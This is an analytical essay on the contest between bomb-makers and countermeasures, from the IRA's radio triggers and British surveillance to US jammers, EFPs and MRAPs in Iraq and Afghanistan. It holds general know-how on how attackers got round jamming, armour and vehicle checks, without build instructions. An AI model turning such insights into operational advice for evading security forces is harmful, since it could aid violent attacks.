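The IRA also did not need the help, which counts against the larger allegation. By Younge's own account, the Cloghoge trigger was a modified product from an American shop, and the idea came from Johnson. The British authorities worked to convict Johnson, and Smith reports that police and Army officers from Northern Ireland testified against him. An agent could still have bought or carried parts on IRA orders while his handlers looked on, because an agent who refused every such job would not have lasted long. But Keeley's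 presence at one attack is weak evidence that this happened.

### What surveillance and arrests disrupted

In September 1983 an IRA unit parked a car bomb at Bessbrook, in County Armagh, to kill soldiers returning to their base. The attack failed because the man with the transmitter had no clear line to the car. Eamon Collins, who planned the attack, later said that Brendan Burns, the bomb-maker, had warned him that if the British got hold of the device, they would crack its new code and rule out sophisticated operations for at least a year. The unit blew up the car that night, partly to avoid having to retrieve it.

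The explosion kept the code secret, but fragments of the device could still be traced to the supplier. According to Younge, forensic scientists found pieces of an electronic part from a batch of 430, 66 of which had gone to a California buyer acting for Johnson. When the FBI questioned Johnson in 1984, he said he had bought the parts for experiments with burglar alarms. The FBI questioned him again in 1986, and he went on working for a defence contractor. In 1987 Irish police found his letters in Maguire's home.

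The FBI started tapping the telephones at Johnson's home and his parents' home on 23 August 1988 and stopped two months later. His lawyers later said that these first taps had produced no foreign intelligence. According to the District of Massachusetts opinion, the surveillance resumed on 15 November. Exactly a month later, the FBI recorded Quigley asking for help with the missile. The surveillance ended by accident on 12 July 1989, when Johnson came out of work unexpectedly and found two FBI agents pulling his dashboard apart to plant a tape recorder. The FBI arrested Johnson, who had taken the agents for thieves.

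Catching an engineer could take far longer than defeating a device. In this case, almost six years had passed since the first of the suspicious bombs, while the Army once made a new IRA device obsolete within three months of finding its parts. But catching an engineer could also do more lasting harm to the group, because an engineer who is still free can design a replacement for a defeated device.

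Relying on people so far apart made the IRA vulnerable. Johnson was beyond the British Army's reach in Massachusetts, but he was useful only if he could communicate with people in Ireland, and every letter, courier and telephone call gave the police a chance to discover them. After the seizure in Dublin, someone signing himself "Liam" asked Reid to warn Johnson not to answer any letter unless he was certain it was genuine. Maguire heard about the American arrests on the radio in July 1989 and went into hiding, first in Northern Ireland and then in Africa, and later served time in American prisons. Burns had already been killed by his own explosives in February 1988. In about a year and a half, the IRA lost an experienced bomb-maker and most of its transatlantic engineering team.

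The work continued after Johnson's arrest. If Younge is right about Cloghoge, the IRA used one of Johnson's ideas there 15 months later. The FBI had stopped him from sending anything new, but the IRA still had what he had already sent. *Aptitude for Destruction* (RAND, 2005) divides learning by armed groups into acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it and storing it. A standing department helps most with storage, because a design that several people know can still be used after the group loses the person who thought of it.

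### Bombs that stopped working

When the IRA's bombs stopped detonating, it had trouble working out why and had to find a remedy by trial and error. RAND takes this episode from the memoir that Collins wrote with Mick McGovern.

Guesswork of this kind is slow because bombs also fail for reasons other than jamming, as the one at Bessbrook did because of where the operator was. If one radio-controlled bomb in three failed anyway (an invented figure), three failures in a row would happen by chance about one time in 27, so three might be enough to make a unit suspect a jammer. At the 1978 rate of 20 radio-controlled bombs a year, the whole IRA would have needed about eight weeks to see three results, and a single unit far longer. It would then have had to test each possible remedy in much the same way. Tests in a workshop in the Republic could show that a bomb was well made, but not that it would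 work against a jammer the IRA had never examined.

Other defences were easier to get around without understanding them. The IRA never needed to know how the security forces' computer system for checking vehicles worked. Its members looked in prosperous areas for a car whose owner would be of no interest to the police, then disguised a similar car to match it. They could tell whether the disguise had worked by whether the soldiers let the car through.

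RAND does not date the failures or say how long they lasted. Burns warned that he expected to lose at least a year if the British cracked a code, which gives some idea of the scale, though in that case the IRA would at least have known what had gone wrong.

### Defences as drag

Even after the IRA found a way round a defence, it often had to keep putting effort into the workaround. RAND calls this a "drag" on a group's performance, which leaves the group less capable than it would be without the defence. Some workarounds took little effort, such as wearing a baseball cap to hide from cameras. Others took effort mostly at the start. For example, the IRA surveyed the blind spots around the Army's observation posts, and the results stayed useful until the Army changed something.

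The IRA had to repeat many of its precautions for every operation. Matching a car to a respectable owner's took so much work that the IRA could not always do it. Members held sensitive conversations on foot and outdoors, and they searched houses and vehicles for listening devices. The security forces sometimes hid transmitters in weapons they found, so the IRA inspected its guns and let fewer people know where it kept them. These precautions were effective. By one account that RAND cites, the police had to abandon virtually all technical surveillance for a considerable time. But the searches took hours that members could have spent on attacks.

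Police officers in Northern Ireland told RAND that the extra work of adapting burdened the IRA more in England, where it worked in small, detached cells among a more hostile population. In Northern Ireland, it had enough people that a unit could get help with the work. A unit usually had four members, according to Horgan and Taylor, so a cell in England would lose a quarter of its strength if precautions occupied one person full time.

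Some of the IRA's precautions in England backfired. It gave its members there false identities with so many supporting documents that they attracted suspicion, because most people cannot produce that much proof of who they are. It also preferred people without criminal records, whom the police had less reason to watch. Two such members blew themselves up in 1991 while planting a bomb at a concert in Hertfordshire, and in 1996 another member's bomb went off too early on a London bus. Choosing people for their clean records may have meant choosing less experienced bombers, but three people are too few to show it, and Burns's experience had not saved him.

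Brendan Hughes, a high-ranking IRA member, said that technology had brought the organisation to "a standstill where it could move very, very little", a remark that RAND takes from a 2001 book by the journalist Peter Taylor. The claim deserves some weight, because Hughes had no obvious reason to flatter the British. But RAND does not say when or where the standstill occurred, and "technology" could mean cameras and listening devices as much as jammers. The standstill can't have been permanent or universal, since the IRA still mounted mortar attacks on Heathrow Airport in 1994. A count of the operations that the IRA planned and then dropped would be better evidence of how much technology hindered it than anyone's recollection, but RAND does not give one.

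## How did jammers and radio-controlled bombs shape each other in Iraq?

Insurgents in Iraq used hundreds of radio-controlled bombs in a single month, compared with about 20 used by the IRA in all of 1978. By 2007 American forces had more than 30,000 jammers in Iraq, and the share of bombs triggered by radio had fallen from a large majority in some areas to about a tenth overall. The number of bombs still rose, to 3,229 in March 2007, as attackers switched first to radio signals that the jammers missed and then to command wires and pressure plates.

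Most of the public record comes from "Left of Boom", Atkinson's 2007 *Washington Post* series, which is based largely on anonymous interviews. Officers reviewed its findings for security, so it probably leaves out some of what the jammers could do. *Military equipment (post-conflict)*, from the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes intelligence papers written at the time, which provide a separate check on some of the dates.

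### The first jammers

In 2002 American troops in Afghanistan found a few bombs with radio triggers, and they had no jammer that could protect a moving vehicle. They sent captured devices home to be examined. According to *The IED problem is getting out of control* (Atkinson, 2007), Navy specialists reconfigured an old jammer that matched the signals well. The jammer, called Acorn, came from a family developed to protect ships in foreign ports. Several dozen Acorns began arriving at Bagram Air Base in November 2002, 45 days after the first request for help.

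The Navy expected the attackers to figure out the Acorn within six months. It was still in use five years later, and more than 2,000 had gone to Afghanistan by then. Over those five years, the bomb-makers kept using successive versions of the same trigger. They may never have worked out why it was failing, or enough vehicles may have lacked an Acorn to make the trigger worth using. American troops could not tell how well the jammer was working, because a patrol that jammed a bomb usually drove on without knowing the bomb was there.

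Before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army feared that Saddam Hussein's forces would blow up oil wells by radio. Its engineers adapted a 1990 device for fooling the fuses of incoming shells into a jammer called Warlock Green, and five of these jammers went in with the invasion force. The Iraqis had not rigged any wells that way. But from early April 2003, radio-controlled bombs and parts for them turned up in the British area of southern Iraq, and attackers used such bombs around Basra on 14 and 28 July.

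Accounts differ on how good these early bombs were. In a November 2003 paper quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, David Williams, an official at the British Ministry of Defence, told the Treasury that the IRA had needed years to develop radio-controlled bombs, whereas Saddam's former supporters had mounted attacks of similar sophistication without a pause after the regime fell. Atkinson describes most of that summer's radio triggers as short-range remote controls from household products and cars, so unreliable that stray signals sometimes killed the person laying the bomb. Williams was asking for £73 million for jammers, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But both descriptions could be accurate, since a few veterans of the old security services could have built good bombs while many beginners built poor ones.

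According to Williams's figures, there were about ten IED attacks a day in American areas, and 80 percent were radio-controlled. The Americans had almost 100 Warlocks in the field by late summer 2003 and more than 500 mobile jammers in Iraq by late spring 2004. Williams expected the first new British jammers in December 2003. He wanted them for only about a quarter of British vehicles, because vehicles moved in groups and could protect one another. He warned that secrecy and the small number of manufacturers limited production.

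In the summer of 2004 the Americans began sending jammers made specifically for short-range triggers. Atkinson (2007) reports that these triggers fell from a substantial majority of all radio triggers in June 2004 to about 6 percent by the summer of 2005. The Pentagon then had 4,200 portable jammers in Iraq. It had also just met a target of 9,727 armoured Humvees there, according to *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09*, an Army War College study by the Australian brigadier Andrew Smith (2011). Atkinson puts the number of larger transport trucks at more than 9,000 in late 2004. Together, these figures give about one jammer for every four or five vehicles, close to the share that Williams thought sufficient. The Americans reached that level two years after the first short-range triggers appeared.

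### Stronger radios and the wait for Duke

The attackers moved to more powerful radios, which many of the jammers could not block. Long-range cordless phones are the best-known example. RANE's *The Pros and Cons of IED Electronic Countermeasures* (2004), dated 24 December, listed radio triggers seen in Iraq, including mobile phones, pagers, two-way radios and simple remote controls, but not cordless phones. By 31 January 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was describing new work against cordless phones in an internal newsletter, which The Intercept published as *Countering Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq* (2005). The NSA would have known about them before a private company like RANE did, but the two dates suggest that the phones spread around the turn of the year, about six months after the jammers for short-range triggers began to arrive.

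Attackers may have found smaller gaps earlier. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2005), an unsigned commentary and a weak source, reports that in autumn 2004 the maker of one jammer heard that some bombs used signals the jammer did not block, and quickly updated it.

Replacing a jammer took much longer than updating one. The Army wanted a single powerful model, Duke, to cover as much of the radio spectrum as possible. In December 2004 it told manufacturers that it would phase out the Warlock, and the Warlock's maker signalled layoffs within days. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up a $2 billion Army budget request until the Pentagon agreed to keep the production line open. In January 2005 the Army ordered 1,440 more Warlocks, half of them the model that jammed short-range triggers.

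Short-range triggers had almost vanished by the summer because of such jammers. That half of the order therefore looks poor in hindsight, but attackers could have gone back to those triggers if the Army had stopped using the jammers. Hunter's staff also argued that Duke was unproven, and for a while they were right. The Army signed the contract in June 2005 and received its first set in November, then delayed deployment for more tests. The first Dukes went overseas in February 2006 and did so badly in Iraq that by late spring officials were considering scrapping them. By then, attackers had been using powerful radios for more than a year.

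Part of the trouble was that Iraq's airwaves were crowded. The invasion and then looters had destroyed most of the country's telephone lines, so 27 million Iraqis relied on mobile phones, walkie-talkies and cordless phones. Duke was a reactive jammer, which monitors the airwaves and transmits only when it detects a signal it is set to target. In principle this disturbs other radios less, but the jammer has to pick out one trigger among thousands of harmless signals. The Marines, who were losing many men to powerful radio-controlled bombs in Anbar province, had already bought a cruder jammer called Chameleon, which transmitted constantly and drowned out everything on the frequencies it was set to jam.

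| Radio trigger | First reports | Main jammers | Spread of the jammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio triggers in Afghanistan | 2002 | Acorn | Several dozen from November 2002; over 2,000 within five years |
| Short-range remote controls in Iraq | Spring and summer 2003 | Warlock Green, then specialised models from summer 2004 | 4,200 jammers of all types by summer 2005 |
| Cordless phones and other powerful radios in Iraq | Winter of 2004 to 2005 | Chameleon, on order from November 2005; Duke, in the field from February 2006 | 13,000 Dukes by mid-2007; over 30,000 jammers of all types |

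No public source gives the date when most American vehicles had a jammer that worked against the triggers then in use. The totals suggest a date between mid-2006 and mid-2007, three to four years after the first radio-controlled bombs in Iraq.

Atkinson reports that the Pentagon had spent more than $3 billion on 14 types of jammer by autumn 2007. Shachtman's *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (2011) puts the eventual total at more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. That would be about $340,000 each, compared with roughly $75,000 in the contracts Atkinson describes. The $17 billion may include research, spare parts and upkeep. Shachtman wrote the article after the main manufacturer invited him in, and the company had little reason to object to a high total.

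### The list of signals in Baghdad

In early spring 2006, 70 percent of bombs in some areas of Iraq were radio-controlled. An Army intelligence officer in Baghdad was keeping a spreadsheet of the radio signals that insurgents used to set them off. *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that it was known as the Mother of All Spreadsheets. A Navy engineer compared the signals with what each of the 14 types of jammer could block. The NSA and Navy and Army specialists in the United States analysed the updated list and recommended new settings, which were emailed to units across Iraq so they could reprogram their jammers.

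The process took weeks, and by the end the list had grown again. A retired lieutenant colonel who had worked on the problem said that the enemy could change in hours or days and the Americans had to manage it "at least in weeks". By 2006 they could respond that quickly to signals within the range of their existing jammers, but any other signal required a new model of jammer.

The number of jammer types made the job harder for the two men in Baghdad, because one new signal could require 14 checks and several different updates. Congress had encouraged the Pentagon to pay for overlapping projects, including multiple jammers, in case some failed. The overlap was still sensible, given how close Duke came to cancellation.

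Recovered bombs were an obvious source for the list, although Atkinson does not trace individual entries. A group of British and American bomb disposal technicians and intelligence analysts had started examining devices in Baghdad in the summer of 2003. *The Birth of the Combined Explosives Exploitation Cell* (Phillips, 2008) describes how they saw a need and organised themselves to meet it.

The Americans were slow to use recovered bombs to trace the people who had built them. The Cerberus Project, a classified proposal of 2004, would have identified bomb-makers by their fingerprints and workmanship. It warned that the chance to keep bomb-making knowledge from spreading was closing. In the first seven months of 2007, technicians examined 112,000 items and recovered about 600 fingerprints a month, or one for every 27 items. In June, 17 matches led to ten arrests. That is few compared with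 roughly 3,000 bombs a month, though a single bomb-maker could have made many of them.

Jamming also deprived the Americans of information, because nobody could examine a bomb that a patrol had jammed and driven past. Duke partly made up for this by logging what it detected. The Army had fielded 32,000 Dukes by 2013, when Military Times' *New gear puts electronic warfare on the offensive* reported that the Army was interested in consolidating these logs in its intelligence databases. It apparently had not yet done so, a decade after the first jammers reached Iraq.

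From 2006 the Pentagon also had one team of scientists build bombs that insurgents might build next, while another worked out how to defeat them. About 100 students from the military academies also played the role of bomb-makers, with instructions to keep their designs cheap and simple. Atkinson does not say whether any of them predicted a trigger that later turned up in Iraq.

### "Jam or talk"

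The jammers often blocked the Americans' own radios. They also interfered with one another, with the links to drones, and with the satellite system that showed commanders where their troops were. An engineer who worked as a contractor in Iraq and Afghanistan said that for patrol leaders "it was either jam or talk". Some soldiers switched their jammers off or left them in their shipping containers. There were rumours that the jammers set off bombs.

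A senior officer in Baghdad told Atkinson that investigations of some fatal attacks had found that proper jamming could have stopped the signal. So a bomb that killed a patrol in 2005 or 2006 might have used a new signal, or an old one against soldiers who had turned off their jammer so they could call for help. A count of successful radio bombs includes both cases, so it can't show by itself how quickly attackers adapted.

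The Army had let its skills in electronic countermeasures decline after the Cold War and had no system for training soldiers to use jammers. When a convoy of four Humvees had two jammers, nobody could tell the soldiers which vehicles should carry them. In early 2006 the Navy, which had used electronic countermeasures for decades, agreed to provide nearly 300 specialists. The first 33 arrived on 15 April. By that summer the share of bombs with radio triggers had fallen below half.

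Montgomery Meigs, the retired general who led the Pentagon's work against IEDs, later called the Navy's contribution "a stroke of genius", though he had recommended such a step himself. The specialists arrived within months of the Duke and Chameleon jammers, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the new equipment. They probably still helped a good deal, because thousands of jammers were already in Iraq, and getting soldiers to switch them on and set them correctly was quicker than building more.

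Jammers also disrupted their own side's radios, a problem that had probably eased by March 2007 but lasted longer than some officers admitted. In January 2007, *Bomb jamming also zaps radio signals* (Vanden Brook, 2007) quoted Pentagon records on how jammers could "cause the loss of all communications" nearby, and reported an urgent request for radios immune to them. In March, a senior Army officer said that the Navy had helped to remove the conflict between jammers and radios, according to Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* (2007). But that summer the Pentagon was still preparing to send about 20 laptops to Baghdad with experimental software to help convoy leaders avoid jamming their own side, according to Nextgov's *The hidden killers*.

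### Back to the wire

The American strategy was to "put them back on the wire," meaning to force bombers to use command wires instead of radio triggers. A command wire should be easier to find than a radio signal, and it keeps the attacker close enough for soldiers to catch.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, British intelligence reported on 1 October, probably in 2004, that command-wire bombs were still fairly uncommon but growing in number, and judged this a "concerted attempt" to get round jamming. Radio-controlled bombs nevertheless remained the most common type until mid-2005, and command-wire bombs became more common from 2006, by the Inquiry's dating.

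Attackers in Iraq had known how to use wires all along. A bomb set off by wire killed an American soldier on the main supply road north of Baghdad in November 2004, while satellites, spy planes and drones were watching that stretch. Like the IRA, the attackers kept using radio as long as they could find signals that worked, and went back to wires in large numbers only when jamming covered most of the alternatives.

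Attackers appear to have invented very little to get past the jammers. By October 2007 about 10 percent of bombs were radio-controlled, 40 percent used command wires, and more than a quarter were victim-operated, many with simple pressure plates. Command wires and pressure plates were both old methods. The more powerful radios were new to the contest, but insurgents could buy them ready-made. Infrared sensors, which set off many of the armour-piercing bombs known as EFPs, were immune to jamming and new to Iraq, but Hezbollah had used them against Israeli forces in Lebanon by 1997.

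By a rough estimate, the number of radio-controlled bombs fell by about two-thirds between January 2006 and July 2007, while the number of other IEDs roughly tripled. In January 2006 there were about 50 IEDs a day, or 1,550 in the month. If half were radio-controlled, there were 775 of each kind. Half is probably low, because the radio-controlled share fell below that only that summer. In July 2007 there were 2,700 IEDs, of which a tenth, or 270, were radio-controlled and 2,430 were not.

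Some of that increase would have happened without the jammers, because, as Smith warns, the number of IEDs also depends on the intensity of the insurgency. But the figures fit a shift to other triggers much better than a defeat of the IED. American deaths from IEDs, which Smith counted from Pentagon announcements, did not begin a sustained fall until late 2007, more than a year after radio triggers began to decline.

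The average bomb did become less dangerous. In June 2007 Meigs said that insurgents had to place six times as many IEDs as in the summer of 2003 to cause casualties at the same rate. He was defending his own agency, but the trend is believable because the monthly number of bombs had grown far faster than the number of casualties. Better armour and training also contributed to it.

The second part of the plan, finding the wires and catching the men at the other end, went less well. Radar could not both penetrate soil and produce an image sharp enough to show a thin wire, and Iraq was full of discarded wire. In northern Iraq, the number of suspected bomb-layers killed rose from 22 a week in autumn 2006 to 71 a week the following spring, but new surveillance aircraft are a more likely explanation than the plan, because a person burying a bomb is exposed whatever its trigger.

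On the night of 7 May 2007, Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Gadson was riding through southern Baghdad in a convoy of four armoured Humvees. Each had a jammer to block radio triggers and a device on its front bumper to protect against infrared ones. The convoy had followed its procedures, but Gadson lost both legs when an attacker in a nearby building set off a bomb through a command wire, an older kind of trigger that neither device protected against.

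Army officials who ran the jammer programme later counted the same shift in Afghanistan as a success. They told Military Times in 2013 that the large number of wires and pressure plates there showed how well their jammers worked. This is fair evidence that the jammers worked against radio triggers, but showing that they made soldiers safer would also require evidence that the other triggers killed fewer people per attack.

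### Many cells in place of one organisation

The IRA's engineering department could develop a trigger and issue it to units. Intelligence analysts described the bombers in Iraq as loose cells of five to ten people, usually including a financier, a bomb-maker, someone to lay the bomb and someone to set it off. A defence official put the number of networks at 169 and said there might be more. Much of the early skill came from three of Saddam's former security organisations, but a radio hobbyist had enough training to make most of the devices. Some bomb-makers advertised their services online with videos of their past attacks.

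The large number of bombs gave Iraqi cells quick feedback. If 160 cells had equally shared the roughly 775 radio-controlled bombs of January 2006, each would have seen three results in under three weeks, compared with about eight weeks for the whole IRA at its 1978 rate. The equal split is only an assumption, and some cells must have been far busier than others. But many groups in Iraq were running their own trials at once, and only one had to find a signal that got past the jammers.

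Those groups had no headquarters to tell them what worked, but their methods still spread. Williams noted in 2003 that attackers tried out tactics and equipment in American areas and that these soon appeared in the British area. Because the groups shared no common design, no single find in Iraq could have had the effect of the British Army's lucky find in the 1980s, which made a new IRA device obsolete. Jammers, however, worked against a whole class of trigger, and they nearly eliminated short-range triggers across all of the cells in about a year.

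The Americans used British experience unevenly. Pentagon secrecy rules barred even close allies from secret information, which made it hard for the Americans to use what the British had learned in Northern Ireland. The British hesitated too. On 30 July 2003 their chiefs of staff discussed whether to help the Americans develop countermeasures and asked for a paper on it. A week later they learned that the paper had been postponed for more consultation. By then, the specialists examining bombs in Baghdad were already working together.

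British equipment would not have solved the problem. Williams wrote that some existing jammers worked in Iraq but that the most significant threats were new. The British approach to design might have transferred better. The British Army had found it best to design a jammer for a soldier's back and then adapt it for vehicles. The Americans did the reverse. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that they sent thousands of jammers to Iraq and Afghanistan before Hunter discovered that none was made for soldiers on foot. A small portable model followed in 2005. The Pentagon planned to have 1,400 backpack jammers in the field by the spring of 2007, but by then bomb makers were already switching from radio triggers to wires.

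## What did attackers do when armour and jamming closed off earlier methods?

Attackers in Iraq responded to armour with larger bombs buried under the road and with explosively formed penetrators (EFPs), charges that turn a metal plate into an armour-piercing projectile. In Afghanistan, insurgents relied mainly on cheap victim-operated bombs made with fertiliser. These bombs contained little metal for a detector to find and used no radio signal for a jammer to block.

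### Armour and buried bombs

When the US Army invaded Iraq, only 2 percent of its 110,000 Humvees had armour. *MRAPs, Irregular Warfare, and Pentagon Reform* (Lamb, Schmidt and Fitzsimmons, 2009) describes how the Army tried to catch up. Soldiers added scrap metal, plywood and sandbags to their own vehicles. The Army ordered Humvees with factory-fitted armour, and production rose from 51 a month in August 2003 to 400 a month in September 2004. It also ordered armour kits for the Humvees it already had, and congressional staff went round manufacturers and suppliers to clear bottlenecks. In September 2004 the Army still had only 5,330 of the 8,105 armoured Humvees it needed.

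As armoured Humvees became more common, insurgents began burying large bombs in the roads. By early 2005 they were attacking every type of American armoured vehicle from the side and from below. The Army did not meet its target for armoured Humvees until that summer, so the attackers had found a workable response before the defence was fully in place.

On 3 August 2005 a buried bomb near Haditha, in western Iraq, destroyed a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier and killed 14 Marines and their interpreter. It was the deadliest roadside bomb American troops had faced there. A Pentagon analyst told Atkinson that the attack showed a buried bomb could demolish any American combat vehicle. Insurgents seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Over the next year, buried-bomb attacks in the Marines' sector rose from a few a month to about four a day. By early summer 2007, buried bombs were killing more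 American troops than all other roadside bombs combined.

Some officials in charge of Army equipment had opposed more armour, arguing that insurgents would simply build bigger bombs. Lamb and colleagues reply that by this logic nobody would ever use armour. A bigger bomb takes more time and material to make and lay, which gives soldiers a better chance of catching the people doing it. This is a sound argument for armour in general, but the rise to four attacks a day shows that the extra work did not deter many bombers in western Iraq.

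The share of bombs that caused any coalition casualties fell from over 50 percent early in the war to less than 10 percent by autumn 2007. But insurgents laid so many more bombs that they killed more Americans than before, according to Lamb and colleagues' figures.

### EFPs and outside supply

The first confirmed explosively formed projectile (EFP) in Iraq appeared in Basra on 15 May 2004. Insurgents used about one a week in spring 2005 and one every other day by that summer. The projectile could pierce the hardest steel on an armoured Humvee, and jammers could not stop the many EFPs that had infrared triggers.

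EFPs were probably deadlier than the average bomb in Iraq. They made up less than 2 percent of IED attacks in the summer of 2005, at one every other day, but they killed 195 Americans and wounded close to 900 between July 2005 and November 2011, according to a declassified count cited by Task & Purpose, a military news site. Lamb and colleagues write that EFPs were never more than 5 to 10 percent of the bombs in Iraq but caused 40 percent of IED casualties. The 40 percent cannot be right for the whole war, because IEDs of all kinds wounded about 20,000 American soldiers from 2004 to 2008. That total comes from the average of 336 a month given in *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat*, a digest of official data from the think tank CSIS. The 40 percent may describe one area or a few bad months.

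American and British officials suspected early on that the weapon came from Iran or from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. For a while the evidence was circumstantial. Time magazine wrote that American officials insisted the weapons were made, or at least designed, in Iran but had failed to produce a direct link.

The most detailed public account of Iran's role is *Karcher v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on claims by wounded soldiers and the families of soldiers who died. The judge found that the Quds Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had armed, trained and paid Shia militias in Iraq. Smugglers brought weapons over the border, and some fighters went to Iran for training. The American military estimated that by August 2007 some of these militias were receiving between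 $750,000 and $3 million a month in funding and equipment. An explosives expert testified that an explosively formed penetrator (EFP) must be made precisely, because small errors can make it miss or fail to penetrate. This suggests that the EFPs were made in a proper workshop, though not necessarily one in Iran.

Iran never appeared in court, so nobody challenged the evidence. The seven experts who testified about Iran's role had all worked for the American military or government. But their testimony is detailed and draws on many documents from the time, including interrogation records.

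The evidence that Iran supplied and trained Shia militias in Iraq is strong, but its link to any single bomb is often a guess, so the number of deaths officials attribute to it is less certain. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iraq* (2019), a one-page summary, says that militants backed by Iran were "probably" responsible for at least 603 American deaths, 17 percent of those killed in action between May 2003 and January 2019. For 448 of the 603, the agency counted everyone killed by an EFP or other IED in areas where Shia militants operated, so the total would include deaths from bombs that other groups laid there. General Joseph Dunford, who gave an earlier estimate of about 500, told Congress in 2015 that the military often suspected Iran without having "the forensics to support that" (UPI, 2019).

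Iraqi militias had outside suppliers, which spared them most of the trial and error that slowed the IRA. The Sun Journal reported that Hezbollah had already proved EFPs in Lebanon, so their arrival in Basra 14 months after the invasion shows little about how fast Iraqis could invent weapons. The Americans also could not reach the workshops and training camps in Iran, much as the British Army could not reach the IRA's workshops south of the Irish border.

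Only some of the attackers had access to Iran's supply of explosively formed penetrators (EFPs). Atkinson calls buried bombs a speciality of Sunni insurgents, whereas EFPs went mainly to Shia militias. Dependence on a supplier also gave the Americans more ways to respond, such as catching smugglers or putting pressure on Tehran, and it let Iran decide how many weapons to send. Training would have reduced this dependence over time. The State Department reported, in a finding the court cites for 2011, that Iran had given militants the ability to assemble explosives designed to defeat armoured vehicles. The Defense Intelligence Agency attributes 29 of the 32 American deaths in Iraq that year (about 91 percent) to Iran-backed militants, up from between 13 and 21 percent in 2004 to 2007. Far fewer Americans were being killed by 2011, but the groups with an outside supplier had remained dangerous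 for longer than the others.

### What MRAPs achieved for $22.7 billion

The United States countered buried bombs with MRAPs, vehicles that have a V-shaped hull to deflect blasts from below and stand high off the ground. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who had pressed for more jammers, said that a vehicle one foot off the ground takes 16 times the blast of one four feet off the ground.

The Army and Marines had used a few MRAPs to clear bombs from roads since 2003. On 17 February 2005 a Marine commander in Iraq sent an urgent request for more. The Marine Corps decided to wait for a future vehicle that would be well protected and mobile, and the Army was even less keen. The Pentagon made no large purchase until Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made MRAPs its top priority in the spring of 2007. Manufacturers then built them quickly, and 10,000 were in Iraq by December 2008. Lamb and colleagues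 therefore blame the delay on the officials who decided what the services needed rather than on the system for buying it.

*Warfighter Support* (Solis, 2009), Government Accountability Office testimony from October 2009, put spending on MRAPs at $22.7 billion. That is close to what Congress had appropriated by the end of fiscal year 2008, so most of it paid for vehicles sent to Iraq. The total later reached $45 billion for nearly 27,000 vehicles.

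The Pentagon based its case for MRAPs on casualties among people inside vehicles hit by bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) cites a May 2008 Pentagon briefing that put the casualty rate at 6 percent for MRAPs, 15 percent for the Abrams tank and 22 percent for the armoured Humvee. Later claims were larger. A 2011 interview with Gates put MRAPs at ten times safer than Humvees, and in 2012 Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion.

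The office that ran the MRAP programme also estimated that the vehicles had saved as many as 40,000 lives, 10,000 of them in Iraq. This is not believable, because 10,000 is more than twice the number of Americans who died in Iraq from all causes between 2003 and 2008, and most MRAPs arrived after the worst of the fighting. The office based its estimate on the number of attacks and the number of troops inside the vehicles, so it must have assumed that a large share of those troops would have died in a Humvee. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* cites a later Pentagon minimum of just over 2,000 lives for both wars, which is far more plausible. The article's writer is not neutral, since his brother survived two bombs in an MRAP.

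Lamb and colleagues report that IEDs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq in November 2007, when MRAPs began to arrive, and only 5 percent in December 2008. A general fall in violence would not explain this, because it would have reduced casualties from other weapons too. But the drop did not last, and the 5 percent probably reflects one quiet month. According to CSIS, IEDs killed 40 American soldiers in about the first nine months of 2009, more than half of the 75 combat deaths that the Defense Intelligence Agency counts for the whole year.

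The main challenge came from two economists, Rohlfs and Sullivan, in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011). They studied about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre of war over 71 months. Because of security rules, the paper does not name the country or the vehicles, but Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) identifies the country as Iraq, the vehicles as Humvees and MRAPs, and the period as May 2004 to March 2010. The economists measured how a battalion's monthly deaths changed as it replaced lighter vehicles with heavier ones, after allowing for differences between months, provinces and units.

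For infantry, replacing light vehicles with moderately armoured ones cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. The economists' preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, a common benchmark for what it is worth spending to prevent one death. Replacing the moderately armoured vehicles with MRAPs made almost no measurable difference to deaths. To meet the benchmark, every 100 MRAPs would have had to prevent about one extra death every six months, but the average estimate for infantry was close to zero.

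The military disputed the findings when they reached the press, as Inside Defense's *Military pushes back as vehicle effort called a 'boondoggle'* (2012) reported. Franz Gayl, a civilian Marine Corps scientist who had lobbied for MRAPs since 2006, gave the most detailed reply. Citing the Pentagon's inspector general, he said that four or five soldiers died in armoured Humvees for every one who died in an MRAP in a similar attack. He also objected to the small sample and the lack of detail about how each soldier had died.

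Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, accept that soldiers are safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off. But they argue that bombers may respond by attacking soldiers on foot, and that troops in safer vehicles may take more risks. Suppose that 100 attacks on a battalion's Humvees kill ten soldiers. After the battalion switches to MRAPs, the bombers make 60 attacks on vehicles, which kill two soldiers, and 40 on foot patrols, which kill eight. In this invented example, each attack on a vehicle kills a third as many soldiers on average, but the battalion loses as many soldiers as before.

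Counting all of a unit's deaths is the better test in principle, and it would also pick up some of the benefits that Gayl claims, such as fewer attacks on units with MRAPs. But it can miss benefits that spread beyond a single unit. If bombers across a province used up their explosives trying to destroy MRAPs, every battalion there would be safer, but the economists adjusted for conditions in each province and month, which would remove that effect from the result. They also conceded that their data left out some of the Army's MRAPs, though they thought the number was small.

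The economists estimated how MRAPs affected injuries but left this out of the cost per life saved. Lamb (2017) is therefore not quite right to complain in *Tell-Tale MRAPS* that their study ignored the wounded. But the omission does make the vehicles look like worse value than they were, because preventing serious injuries was a large part of the case for them.

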